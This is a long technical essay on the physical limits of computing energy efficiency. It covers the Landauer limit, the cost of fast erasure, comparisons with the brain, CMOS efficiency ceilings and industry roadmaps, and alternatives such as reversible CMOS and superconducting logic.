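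A computer doesn't have to turn all this energy into heat. In Jun and colleagues' experiment the hill was 13 *kT* high, but erasing the bit took only 0.71 *kT*, because they recovered most of the energy they used to reshape the landscape. Ordinary CMOS circuits recover none of the energy they use to charge a capacitor, so it all ends up as heat. Tens of *kT* per switch is therefore a minimum for conventional circuits but not for every possible computer.

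### The cost of speed

Landauer's minimum also assumes that erasure is infinitely slow. A particle moving through a fluid meets a friction force proportional to its speed. If it covers a distance *d* in time *τ*, its speed is *d*/*τ*, and the energy lost to friction is proportional to *d*²/*τ*. For memories of this kind, the total is

heat = *kT* × (ln 2 + *B*/*τ*)

where *B* is a time that depends on the device and the method of erasure. For Bérut and colleagues' bead, *B* was about 8 seconds, so by this formula a one-second erasure would release nearly 9 *kT*.

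*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (Barros, Whitelam and colleagues, 2026) studied a vibrating beam, which loses much less energy to friction. Slow erasures followed the same formula, with a *B* of about 4 milliseconds for a simple method. The formula failed for erasures shorter than about 2 milliseconds, the time the beam takes to exchange heat with the air. The memory then warms up during the erasure, which raises the minimum from 0.69 *kT* to 1 *kT*. Friction adds a further term that still grows as 1/*τ*.

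The team trained a neural network to find better ways of moving the valleys. For an erasure lasting one oscillation, the method it found needed a quarter of the work of the simple method. In the team's theoretical bound, the friction term for a beam of given stiffness is proportional to the height of the hill, so doubling that height to prevent errors also doubles the extra work of erasing quickly.

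In November 2026, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-erasure energy-cost lower bound and its first-order correction under restricted control*, derived the minimum for very fast erasure in a memory with high friction. They assumed that designers can't reshape the landscape freely and can only tilt it or add a simple bowl-shaped curve. The minimum work is then

work = *m*₂*q*² / [*μτ*(*m*₂ + *q*²)]

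Here *m*₂ is the particle's average squared distance from the centre at the start, and *μ* measures how easily it moves. The distance *q* depends on the required success rate. For a 99.9% success rate, for example, the erasure must move the particle across the centre from all but the farthest 0.1% of starting positions on the wrong side.

As the required success rate approaches 100%, *q*² usually becomes much larger than *m*₂, and the work approaches *m*₂/*μτ*. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't raise the work for a given memory without limit. Designers with full control of the landscape could halve the work, because they would need to move the particle only when it starts on the wrong side. Erasure in a finite time always has some chance of error, as *Optimal Finite-Time Thermodynamics of Effective Two-Level Systems* (2025) notes.

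These values of *B* don't apply to transistors, which are far smaller and faster than beads or beams, but the general trade-off between speed and heat does.

### From bits to FLOP

Comparing a chip with the limit requires an estimate of how many bits an operation erases. An operation that replaces two 16-bit numbers with one 16-bit result loses about 16 bits if the inputs are random. A real circuit loses many more, because it also discards the outputs of the gates inside it. A 16-bit floating-point multiplication consists mainly of multiplying two 11-bit numbers, which takes 121 AND gates and about 110 one-bit adders of roughly five gates each. Including the remaining steps, a reasonable round estimate is 1,000 gates per operation.

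The table compares three possible minimums with Nvidia's B200, which uses 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation at its peak. The last two columns show when chips would reach each minimum if efficiency doubled every 1.57 or every 2.6 years from 2024.

| Minimum for one 16-bit operation | Joules | B200 uses | Reached at 1.57 years | Reached at 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits erased at *kT* ln 2 | 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10 million times more | 2060 | 2084 |
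| 1,000 gates at 0.82 *kT* | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 130,000 times more | 2051 | 2068 |
| 1,000 reliable gates at 60 *kT* | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1,800 times more | 2041 | 2052 |

The last row is the most relevant to conventional chips, but it leaves out the energy used to move data along wires and to and from memory. Using shorter numbers hardly changes the first row, because if a 4-bit operation takes a quarter of the energy and erases a quarter of the bits, the chip is no closer to the limit.

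Published estimates of the gap vary just as widely. DeBenedictis and colleagues wrote in 2016 that computers operated at only 100 to 10,000 times the limit. Their estimate is probably this low because they considered single logic operations rather than complete arithmetic operations. Chen, Leugering and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-efficiency Limits on Training AI Systems using Learning-in-Memory*, extrapolate from the energy use of real AI systems to project that a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would take about 10¹⁶ joules. This is 10⁻¹² joules per operation, or about 20 million times the first minimum in the table.

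Memory accounts for part of the gap. Chen and colleagues put the energy barrier between stored values at about 10⁻¹⁴ joules in memories that store data as charge or polarisation, and up to 10⁻¹² joules in some that store it as resistance. Even the lower figure is about 40,000 times the 63 *kT* calculated above. The researchers propose memories with barriers that start low during training, when values change often, and rise as the model settles. In theory this would cut the energy for the same run to between 10⁸ and 10⁹ joules, but the estimate covers only updating the stored parameters, not running a complete computer.

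### Does the trend end in 2048?

According to a popular extrapolation of Koomey's law, computers will reach the Landauer limit around 2048. This assumes that computers in 2011 used ten million times the minimum energy and that efficiency keeps doubling every 1.57 years. A ten-million-fold improvement would take 23.3 doublings, or 36.5 years.

The assumed pace was already out of date in 2011. At the slower pace since 2000, a doubling every 2.6 years, the same gap would close around 2072.

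The size of the gap is also questionable. The most efficient laptop in Koomey's data, from 2009, used 2.3 × 10⁻⁹ joules per computation, about 800 billion times the minimum for erasing one bit. The gap shrinks to a factor of ten million only if each computation must erase tens of thousands of bits. If each must erase only one, efficiency would not reach the minimum until about 2071, even at the old pace of improvement.

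The table for AI chips gives dates between 2041 and 2084, depending on the pace of improvement and on what counts as the minimum. The 2048 date is therefore one result among many and not a firm date for the end of progress. Progress in conventional chips should slow well before they reach any of these minimums, because CMOS has tighter practical limits. Reversible computers could in principle go below all of these minimums.

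In 1985 the physicist Richard Feynman estimated that computers could in theory become about 10¹¹ times more energy-efficient. If efficiency doubled every 1.57 years until 2000 and every 2.6 years from then until 2024, it rose about 450,000-fold. That leaves a factor of about 220,000, close to the middle row of the table. If efficiency kept doubling every 2.6 years, it would reach Feynman's limit in about 2070. Feynman's estimate and the Landauer calculation roughly agree on how much improvement remains possible, but neither shows whether engineers will achieve it.

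### Is the brain close to the limit?

The human brain, a natural comparison for AI hardware, uses about 20 watts. Its efficiency is hard to state because nobody knows how many FLOP/s would match what it does. Estimates commonly range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Joules per operation | Compared with the B200 at 16 bits | Multiple of the 16-bit erasure minimum |
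|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 4.5 times less efficient | about 40 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 22 times more efficient | about 400,000 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2,200 times more efficient | about 4,000 |

AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain's energy efficiency is about six orders of magnitude below the thermodynamic limit, which would leave AI a lot of room to surpass the brain. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, disagrees. In a summary reproduced in the 2023 post *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he argues that the brain is close to the best practical trade-off between size, speed and energy for a 10-watt computer.

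Cannell starts from the energy needed for reliability, which he puts at about 1 electronvolt (39 *kT*) per bit. He adds that besides switching, a synapse, the connection between two nerve cells, stores a connection strength, multiplies incoming signals by it and adjusts it as the brain learns. Because a synapse represents numbers by amounts of a substance, it needs many particles to be precise. Cannell estimates that the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules. At 10¹⁵ operations per second, this comes to about 1 watt, and he estimates that carrying signals takes perhaps another watt. On these figures, the brain's power use is within a factor of ten of his minimum.

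*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply by the blogger DaemonicSigil, disputes each step. It argues that a computer can recover most of the energy that keeps a bit reliable, and that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. It also argues that physics doesn't require a multiplier to represent numbers as amounts of a substance. A digital multiplier that discards two 8-bit inputs needs at most 0.32 electronvolts, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure.

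Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which erase information at every step and don't recover the energy. He considers the alternatives impractical because optical components are too large for short connections on a chip and superconducting wires need extreme cooling. He also agreed that he should say "limits for conventional computation". With that qualification, his claim no longer contradicts the thermodynamic calculation, but it depends on engineering judgements that future inventions could overturn.

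The claim is uncertain even for conventional computers. A commenter on the prize post objected that each signal across a synapse uses about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, and that thousands of ions cross the cell membrane as the signal travels on. Cells must then spend energy to pump them all back. Cannell answered that precision requires this many molecules. If the molecules were independent, their number would vary randomly by about √10,000, or 100, which is 1% of the total and gives a precision of six or seven bits. But nerve cells release these molecules in packets of thousands, so the real precision must be much lower. Cannell's answer therefore doesn't fully resolve the objection, and the estimate may overstate the brain's efficiency.

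The brain shows that a physical system can reach its level of efficiency at body temperature, but it doesn't rule out more efficient systems. AI may not need to match the brain's efficiency. Another commenter noted that if an AI system were as capable as a person but drew a thousand times the brain's power, its electricity would still cost less than a minimum-wage worker's pay. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $2 an hour. Cannell replied that efficiency still matters at large scale, because 5 terawatts, which he gave as an upper bound on the world's power production, could run only 250 million such systems.

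## How far present chip technology can still improve

CMOS chips should reach practical limits before they reach any of the thermodynamic minimums. In 2023 Ho and colleagues estimated those limits by calculating how many operations per joule a CMOS chip could do if engineers optimised it for energy alone.

The estimate covers CMOS, defined as digital chips that represent information as electric charge, turn nearly all the energy of each switching operation into heat, and keep memory separate from logic. This definition includes new transistor shapes but excludes optical links, carbon nanotubes and reversible circuits.

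### The model

The model has one term for transistors and one for the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

The second term is the energy, *CV*², used to charge and discharge a wire. Both terms are for 4-bit arithmetic, because the aim was an upper bound on efficiency and arithmetic on shorter numbers uses less energy.

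| Quantity | Range | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Switches per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads | 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nanometres | 49 |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 to 3,000 | 300 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 volts | 0.24 |

The midpoints are geometric, so 300 is ten times the lowest number of switches and a tenth of the highest.

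Ho and colleagues estimated the energy per switch by raising the Landauer limit one to two orders of magnitude to allow for reliability, which gave a range of 7 *kT* to 240 *kT*. The low end looks too low for a conventional chip, since the reliability calculation for a chip the size of the H100 gave 46 to 63 *kT*. The midpoint of their range, 42 *kT*, is close to that result.

**Switches.** A 4-bit multiplier needs 16 AND gates, 8 full adders and 4 half adders, or 368 transistors. The team assumed that designers could trim this to 300. Typically only about 10% of a chip's transistors switch in any clock cycle, so the minimum is 30 switching transistors. The maximum of 3,000 allows for ten times the 300 transistors, all switching. The tenfold overhead is based on the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it does per clock cycle. If a third of them serve 16-bit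 arithmetic, that is about ten times the roughly 4,800 in a bare 16-bit multiplier.

Ho and colleagues' range for the capacitance per metre of wire runs from the value in every industry roadmap they checked from 2007 to 2022 down to a tenth of it. The bottom of the range is optimistic, because better insulation between wires could lower capacitance about fourfold at most. They used the H100's power and clock speed to infer about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the gate pitch (the distance between neighbouring gates) of 48 nanometres, and assumed that this ratio would hold as transistors shrink. The upper end of their range for wire length uses the industry roadmap's pitch of 38 nanometres for 2037. The lower end uses a transistor only 2.5 nanometres wide, with a gate about as long as one repeating unit of the silicon crystal. They also assumed that each switch charges one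 wire.

**Voltage.** Present chips use about 0.7 volts, and the roadmap projects 0.6. In theory a transistor can switch at 0.036 volts, but Ho and colleagues considered that unrealistic for complex circuits. Studies of real circuit designs found the lowest energy use at around 0.2 volts, because below that leakage wastes more energy than the lower voltage saves. Ho and colleagues set the minimum at 0.1 volts to leave some room for improvement.

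### Why the model leaves out leakage

The formula omits leakage, which would use most of an H100's power at 10 nanoamps per transistor. But FinFETs can leak far less. One measurement implies about 0.0002 nanoamps per transistor, which would waste 0.01 watts across the H100's 80 billion transistors. That would hardly matter even at the model's efficiency ceiling, where the chip's 16-bit arithmetic would take about 3.4 watts.

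This argument is weaker at the lowest voltages in the range. At room temperature, a transistor's current changes at most tenfold for every 60-millivolt change in gate voltage. With a 0.1-volt supply, a transistor therefore passes at most 46 times as much current when on as when off. If it leaks only 0.0002 nanoamps, it needs about 30 nanoseconds to charge a wire with the model's midpoint capacitance, while the H100's clock cycle lasts about half a nanosecond. Engineers could make it faster only by letting it leak more. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is negligible only at high enough voltages, and suggest adding it to the model for low voltages.

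### The ceiling

With every quantity at its midpoint, the transistors use 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁹ × 300, or about 5.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation. The wires use 6.3 × 10⁻¹¹ × 4.9 × 10⁻⁸ × 300 × 0.06, or about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. The total is 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, or 9.3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew a random value for each quantity from its range, giving each order of magnitude equal weight. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, half the figure that midpoints give.

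The simulated mean is lower because the two terms add. Suppose the transistor term is ten times its midpoint and the wire term is a tenth of its midpoint. These deviations cancel on a logarithmic scale, but the total is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, five times the midpoint total. The result is much the same if the wire term is the high one. Mismatches like these always raise the total, so the average energy is higher than the midpoint total. The team also allowed for unknown correlations between the quantities, which widened the spread of the wire term and strengthened the effect.

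Some of the randomly drawn combinations of values are physically impossible. With the shortest wires, lowest capacitance and lowest voltage, charging a wire takes 2.5 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is less than the Landauer limit, and moves about a sixth of an electron. These combinations distort the result only slightly, because the transistor term then makes up most of the total. For this best case, the paper's table lists 1.3 × 10¹⁸ operations per joule when only the wires' energy is counted, but calculating the figure from the paper's ranges gives 1.3 × 10¹⁹.

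The ceiling is for 4-bit operations, which the H100 does not support. To compare the two, Ho and colleagues assumed that the energy per operation grows with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation then takes 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one, which puts the 16-bit ceiling at 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. They estimate a 50% chance that efficiency stops improving before reaching this ceiling.

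The simulated results have a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of five in either direction, so Ho and colleagues summarise the remaining room for improvement as 50-fold to 1,000-fold.

### From a ceiling to a date

A 207-fold gain takes 7.7 doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach the ceiling after about 15 years. At a doubling every 2.7 years, the pace Ho and colleagues cite for GPUs, reaching it would take about 21 years.

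The table repeats the calculation starting from NVIDIA's Rubin chip, using NVIDIA's published speeds and the lower of the chip's two power settings, 1.8 kilowatts. That gives 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule at 16 bits and 1.9 × 10¹³ at 4 bits. The years in brackets show the effect of moving the ceiling by one standard deviation.

| Starting point | Gain left | Doubling every 2 years | Doubling every 2.7 years |
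|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022), 16-bit | 207-fold | 2037 (2033–2042) | 2043 (2036–2049) |
| Rubin (2026), 16-bit | 130-fold | 2040 (2035–2045) | 2045 (2039–2051) |
| Rubin (2026), 4-bit | 240-fold | 2042 (2037–2046) | 2047 (2041–2054) |

At 16 bits, efficiency rose only 1.6-fold in the four years between the H100 and Rubin, so the date is now two to three years later. About a third of the simulated outcomes should fall outside the bracketed years. If the distribution is log-normal, a 95% interval for the last row runs from 2033 to 2051 at the faster pace and from 2035 to 2060 at the slower one.

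Progress would probably slow before these dates. On a logistic S-curve, the growth rate has already fallen by a quarter when efficiency reaches a quarter of the ceiling. That is two doublings, or four to five years, before a steady exponential would reach the ceiling.

### Fewer bits

Shortening numbers saves less energy on real chips than the square rule predicts. Rubin is 8.75 times as fast at 4 bits as at 16, and the B200 is about four times as fast. A multiplier's gate count grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, but the wires and storage that carry the numbers grow only linearly.

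This makes the 207-fold figure less certain. If a 4-bit operation took a quarter of the energy of a 16-bit one, the same 4-bit ceiling would imply 1.2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule at 16 bits, or 840 times the H100's efficiency. The 240-fold figure is the better guide for AI chips because it compares Rubin with the ceiling directly at 4 bits, without a conversion.

### Shorter wires and lower voltage

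The central estimate requires wires about a fifth as long as today's, a third of the capacitance per metre and a third of the voltage. The roadmap that Ho and colleagues used for their upper bounds projects much smaller reductions by 2037. The next table starts from the midpoint calculation and replaces these values with the roadmap's.

| Assumptions | 4-bit operations per joule | Multiple of Rubin |
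|---|---|---|
| All midpoints | 9.3 × 10¹⁵ | 480 |
| Wires of 190 nanometres | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 190 |
| No fall in capacitance per metre | 4.4 × 10¹⁵ | 230 |
| Supply of 0.6 volts | 2.6 × 10¹⁵ | 130 |
| All three roadmap values | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 12 |
| Roadmap wires and capacitance, supply of 0.1 volts | 6.0 × 10¹⁵ | 310 |

With all three roadmap values, only a 12-fold gain remains. Chips would achieve it between 2033 and 2036 at the two rates used above.

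More recent plans support the pessimistic value for wire length. Imec, a Belgian research centre that works with the leading chipmakers, expects the gate pitch to fall only from today's 48 nanometres to 39 by 2038, according to Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. If wires are five times as long as the gate pitch, they would then be 195 nanometres long. But that multiple may be too high, because imec also plans to stack transistors, which would reduce the height of a standard block of logic from 132 nanometres to 50. The block's area would then fall about threefold, and wires could shorten to perhaps 130 nanometres.

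Voltage matters most, as the last two rows show. A long-standing objection to running chips at 0.1 volts is that no two transistors on a chip are identical. At very low voltage, a small imbalance between a gate's transistors stops the gate from restoring its signal to a clean 0 or 1. If one such gate were enough to spoil a circuit of thousands of gates, hardly any circuit would work.

In November 2026, McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, showed by simulation that circuits tolerate these failures surprisingly well. They tested two kinds of adder and two kinds of multiplier and found that

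chance of circuit failure ≈ ½ × number of gates × (chance of gate failure)^*k*

The exponent *k* rises as the voltage falls, and reaches about 8 at 84 millivolts. At that voltage, a failed gate passes on a slightly weakened signal instead of sticking at 0 or 1. A working gate further along restores the signal, so the circuit fails only if about eight gates in a cluster fail together. With 10,000 gates and a 1% chance of failure for each, about 100 gates fail, but the formula gives a circuit failure probability of only 5 × 10⁻¹³. This extrapolates well beyond the simulations, in which the lowest failure rates were about 10⁻⁸.

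McCourt and his colleagues think such circuits could cut the energy of running AI models by a factor of 10 to 100. Two other obstacles are leakage and the errors that heat and uneven timing cause. The team proposes to limit leakage by dividing the arithmetic into very short stages, so that few transistors sit idle. It would correct the errors with error-correcting codes, one of which needs 19 bits to represent a 12-bit number. Nobody has built the chip, so operation at 0.1 volts is still theoretical.

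### Energy for memory

Ho and colleagues counted only wires as short as those inside an arithmetic unit, although they acknowledge that real programs also need memory. At the simulated ceiling, a 4-bit operation takes 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules. Reading a 4-bit number from DRAM takes about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ joules, based on their figure of 5 picojoules per bit for present chips. A chip at the ceiling would therefore have to use each number about 94,000 times before arithmetic took as much energy as memory, compared with about 400 times for Rubin.

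If a program used each number 1,000 times and DRAM didn't improve, memory alone would limit the chip to 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only 2.6 times Rubin's peak efficiency. Engineers can reduce the energy used by memory by keeping more data on the chip, but sending a bit across the chip still takes 0.6 picojoules, thousands of times the energy per operation at the ceiling. The ceiling applies to arithmetic, and the energy needed to move data will limit many real workloads well before they reach it.

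Some estimates of present energy use are far above the chips' specifications. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives 0.1 to 5 picojoules for the logic of one multiplication and addition, but 10 to 100 picojoules per operation for a whole GPU or TPU system. Nvidia's figures for a full Rubin site imply 0.63 picojoules per 16-bit operation at peak speed. The higher figures fit workloads that wait for memory, such as generating text for a single user.

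### The 100-femtojoule floor

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala, 2026) puts the energy floor for CMOS at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation and cites Ho and colleagues as one of two sources. But the efficiency ceiling in Ho and colleagues' paper corresponds to 3.4 femtojoules per operation at 16 bits, about 30 times less, and 0.2 femtojoules at 4 bits. Ho and colleagues also list the energy use of present chips, at about 150 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, which may be the source of the confusion.

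A floor of 100 femtojoules per operation is also meaningful only for a particular number format. The B200 uses 440 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, so if the floor applies to 16-bit operations, chip efficiency could still improve a little more than fourfold. Rubin already uses 51 to 66 femtojoules per 4-bit operation, so 100 femtojoules can't be a floor for CMOS arithmetic in general.

### The industry roadmap and the noise limit

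The industry's own forecast, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems, projects much less improvement in the transistor itself. In *Continued Efficiency Scaling of General Digital Compute via Reversible Computing* (2022), Michael Frank calculated from the roadmap's 2022 edition that the energy efficiency of basic logic would only double by 2037. By then, switching one channel of a transistor would move about 14 electrons and use about 80 *kT* of energy. Frank worked on reversible computing at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States and presented these limits as a reason to invest in it.

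In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) estimated that another fourfold gain might be possible after the end of the roadmap before thermal noise became a problem. The total gain would then be about eightfold.

The roadmap's limit is so much tighter because it applies the noise limit to a single channel within a transistor. A logic gate contains several channels and must also charge wires and the inputs of other gates, which multiplies the energy 30 to 40 times. The roadmap expects the energy of a typical logic signal to reach its minimum of 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules around 2030. In Ho and colleagues' midpoint calculation, a switch and its wire together take only 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, about 560 times less. With 300 switches per operation, the roadmap's signal energy would allow 1.7 × 10¹³ 4-bit operations per joule, slightly fewer than Rubin already achieves.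 So either a real 4-bit operation must take fewer than 300 switches at that signal energy, or the circuits in an AI chip must use less energy per signal.

Computers could become more than eight times as efficient even if devices can't, because design can improve too. Frank and Edwards compare two supercomputers that each led the TOP500 list, ASCI Red of 1997 and Frontier of 2022. Efficiency rose about 42,000-fold, of which they attribute a factor of 200 to devices and 208 to design. To reach Ho and colleagues' ceiling with only eightfold better devices, design would have to contribute another factor of 26. This looks difficult for arithmetic, since removing all the B200's overhead would improve its 16-bit efficiency less than threefold. Combined with eightfold better devices, that would give at most about a 24-fold gain, well below the 130-fold that the model allows at 16 bits, but still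 enough for a decade of progress at present rates.

The roadmap may be too pessimistic. TSMC's claimed savings for N2 and A14 multiply to about a twofold improvement by 2028, which would match the roadmap's entire forecast improvement nine years early. But TSMC chose the circuits behind its figures, and the figures include layout improvements that a forecast for a single gate leaves out. Hiramoto and Wakabayashi report in *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology* that switching energy still falls more slowly than in the past in the roadmap's 2024 edition. They attribute the slowdown mainly to physical limits and to unwanted capacitance and resistance around the transistor.

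TSMC's chair in 2021, Mark Liu, was far more optimistic. According to Bits&Chips' *Chip shrinking in the era of system scaling*, he extended a trend of doubling "energy-efficient performance" every two years to 2040. If this means operations per joule, it is a 700-fold gain in 19 years. At that rate, chips starting from the A100, the leading AI chip at the time, would pass Ho and colleagues' 16-bit ceiling by about 2038. Liu's forecast can therefore hold only if the ceiling is higher than their central estimate or chips use something other than CMOS.

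### How earlier predicted limits fared

Many past predictions of a limit were too pessimistic. In 2005 Frank estimated that the technology of the day could reach at most about 10 billion 64-bit operations per second per watt. The supercomputer Frontier achieved 52 billion in 2022. Frontier used much newer transistors, so this doesn't refute his estimate, but anyone who had taken it as a limit for CMOS would have been wrong by a factor of five within 17 years.

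In the early 2000s, the industry roadmap projected that leakage would dominate processors' power use by the end of the decade. Ho and colleagues cite a 2014 study that found leakage accounted for less than 2%. Engineers avoided the problem partly because they stopped lowering the threshold voltage, which meant giving up further energy savings.

Some predictions have also been too optimistic. An earlier roadmap paper, described in Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*, predicted that the gate pitch would stop shrinking at 24 nanometres. Shrinking slowed long before that point. The most advanced processes in 2026 have a gate pitch of 45 to 50 nanometres, and imec doesn't expect it to fall below 39 by 2038.

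*Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) quotes two lessons that Paolo Gargini, who chaired the industry roadmap, drew from this history. The first is that predictions of engineering limits have always been wrong because someone found the right improvement. The second is that fundamental limits do exist. The first lesson overstates the case, because one of the paper's examples, the move to several processors per chip, got around the limit on clock speed without removing it.

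The best prediction was Dennard and his colleagues' 1974 warning about current below the threshold voltage, which they based on transistor physics. Ho and colleagues' energy per switch has a similar physical basis, but their wire lengths, capacitance and voltage are engineering forecasts. Past forecasts of that kind have been both too high and too low. The 12-fold and 310-fold results differ only in the supply voltage, and together they show the uncertainty better than the single figure of 207.

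## Technologies that might replace present chips

Ho and colleagues' ceiling applies only to CMOS as they defined it, and each of the main alternatives fails to meet at least one condition of that definition. Some alternatives change the technology, while others keep the silicon transistor but change the design.

| Candidate | What does the computing | Kind of change | Suitable work |
|---|---|---|---|
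| Reversible CMOS | Silicon transistors with a supply that takes energy back | Design | Any, in principle |
| Superconducting logic | Josephson junctions | Technology | Any, in principle |
| Optical computing | Light in tiny waveguides | Technology, for multiplication only | Matrix multiplication |
| Analogue in-memory computing | Memory cells that also multiply | Technology if the cells are new devices, otherwise design | Running neural networks, hardly training them |
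| Thermal-noise chips | Noisy circuits, usually silicon | Mostly design | Random sampling, some algebra and optimisation |

### Reversible CMOS

An ordinary gate connects its output straight to the full supply voltage, and half of *CV*² becomes heat in the transistor. An adiabatic gate raises the supply gradually instead, so the capacitor nearly keeps up and little voltage drops across the transistor. If the charge *CV* flows evenly over a time *t*, the current is *CV*/*t*, and in a resistance *R* it produces

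heat = (*CV*/*t*)² × *R* × *t* = (*RC*/*t*) × *CV*²

Charging a circuit of resistance *R* and capacitance *C* with a supply voltage that ramps up over a time *t* loses 2*RC*/*t* of the energy lost in ordinary charging. A ramp that lasts 20 times *RC* therefore loses a tenth as much, and doubling its length halves the loss. When the supply ramps down, the charge flows back into it. To withdraw charge without loss, the circuit needs a signal that matches the stored value, so a fully adiabatic computer must also avoid erasing information, as in Bennett's scheme.

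Running adiabatic logic more slowly doesn't remove every loss. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16 nm FinFET*, simulated a common type of adiabatic gate in a TSMC process. The transistor that returns the charge stops conducting once the supply falls below its threshold voltage, and the energy of the remaining charge is lost as heat. The gate also briefly charges the wrong one of its two outputs. Both losses are the same at any speed, and leakage loss increases with longer cycles. For a cycle of length *t*, if the adiabatic loss is *A*/*t* and the leakage loss is *Pt*, their sum is smallest when the two are equal, at 2√(*AP*). Reducing leakage 100-fold therefore lowers this minimum only tenfold, and reaching it requires running at a tenth of the speed.

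In these simulations, adiabatic gates used as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary ones. *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) found similar savings, up to 3.8-fold for single gates and 5.3-fold for an adder. Łukowski and colleagues got their best results at reduced frequencies and raised supply voltages. Raising the voltage makes ordinary logic look worse because its losses grow with the square of the voltage. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes software for designing adiabatic circuits, warns that an energy figure for such a circuit means little unless the circuit's speed is also given.

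The measured gain is much smaller. In 2025, the London start-up Vaire Computing tested a 22-nanometre chip called Ice River, which used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that, at 500 megahertz, an adder used 29% less energy than with a standard square-wave supply (a factor of 1.41), and a simple bank of capacitors used 44% less (a factor of 1.77). Simulations had led Vaire to expect a 50% saving, as Clarke reported in *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*. A 30% saving is about what TSMC's customers get from moving one process generation, from N3E to N2.

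Several overheads reduce the gain:

- **Paired signals.** Every signal travels with its opposite, and one of the two charges in every cycle. In an ordinary chip only about 10% of transistors switch in a cycle, so an adiabatic gate must recover some 90% of its energy to break even with an average ordinary gate. Matrix circuits are busier, which makes the comparison easier.
- **Timing.** Successive gates need supplies that rise one after another, in four phases. In Łukowski and colleagues' 4-bit comparator, 11 of the 22 gates only delay signals to keep them in step.
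- **The supply itself.** A resonator of quality *Q* loses about 2π/*Q* of its stored energy per cycle. Frank and Edwards reached a *Q* of about 3,000 in simulation with a simple load, a loss of 0.2%, but coils on a chip usually manage only 10 to 20. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models a circuit with a different kind of inductor that loses about a thirtieth of its energy per cycle.

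The largest overhead of adiabatic switching is the extra silicon it needs. Frank and Edwards calculated that it could let a chip with 2022 transistors do 21 times as much work at the same power, but only at 0.18 watts per square centimetre, compared with about 86 for an H100. By their model, matching the output of an ordinary chip with an H100's power density would take roughly 22 times as much silicon. In their most favourable case the gain was about 400-fold, at a far lower power density still.

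Chips are expensive compared with the electricity they use. An H100 that draws 700 watts for four years uses about $2,450 of electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the chip costs $26,000. Saving all of that electricity would not pay for one extra chip, let alone 21. Using more chips to save power looks better if they are priced at manufacturing cost, without Nvidia's profit, and better still where the grid can't supply more power at any price. Frank and Edwards propose stacking many layers of circuits that give off little heat, which would save space but would not make the circuits cheaper to manufacture.

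Reversible CMOS has a great advantage over the other candidates because existing factories can make it. Vaire plans to have a commercially competitive reversible chip by 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples. Vaire's chips were still a proof of concept in April 2026, Peddie wrote in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*.

### Superconducting logic

A Josephson junction consists of two superconductors with a thin barrier between them. Current crosses the barrier without resistance up to a critical value. Above that value, the junction briefly develops a voltage and lets one quantum of magnetic flux into or out of a loop, where its presence or absence can represent a bit. Switching the junction takes roughly the critical current times the flux quantum, typically 10⁻⁴ amperes × 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ webers = 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation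 energy-efficient AI systems* puts the switching energy of a modern transistor at 3 to 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules, 150 to 250 times as much. Superconducting wires also carry signals with almost no loss.

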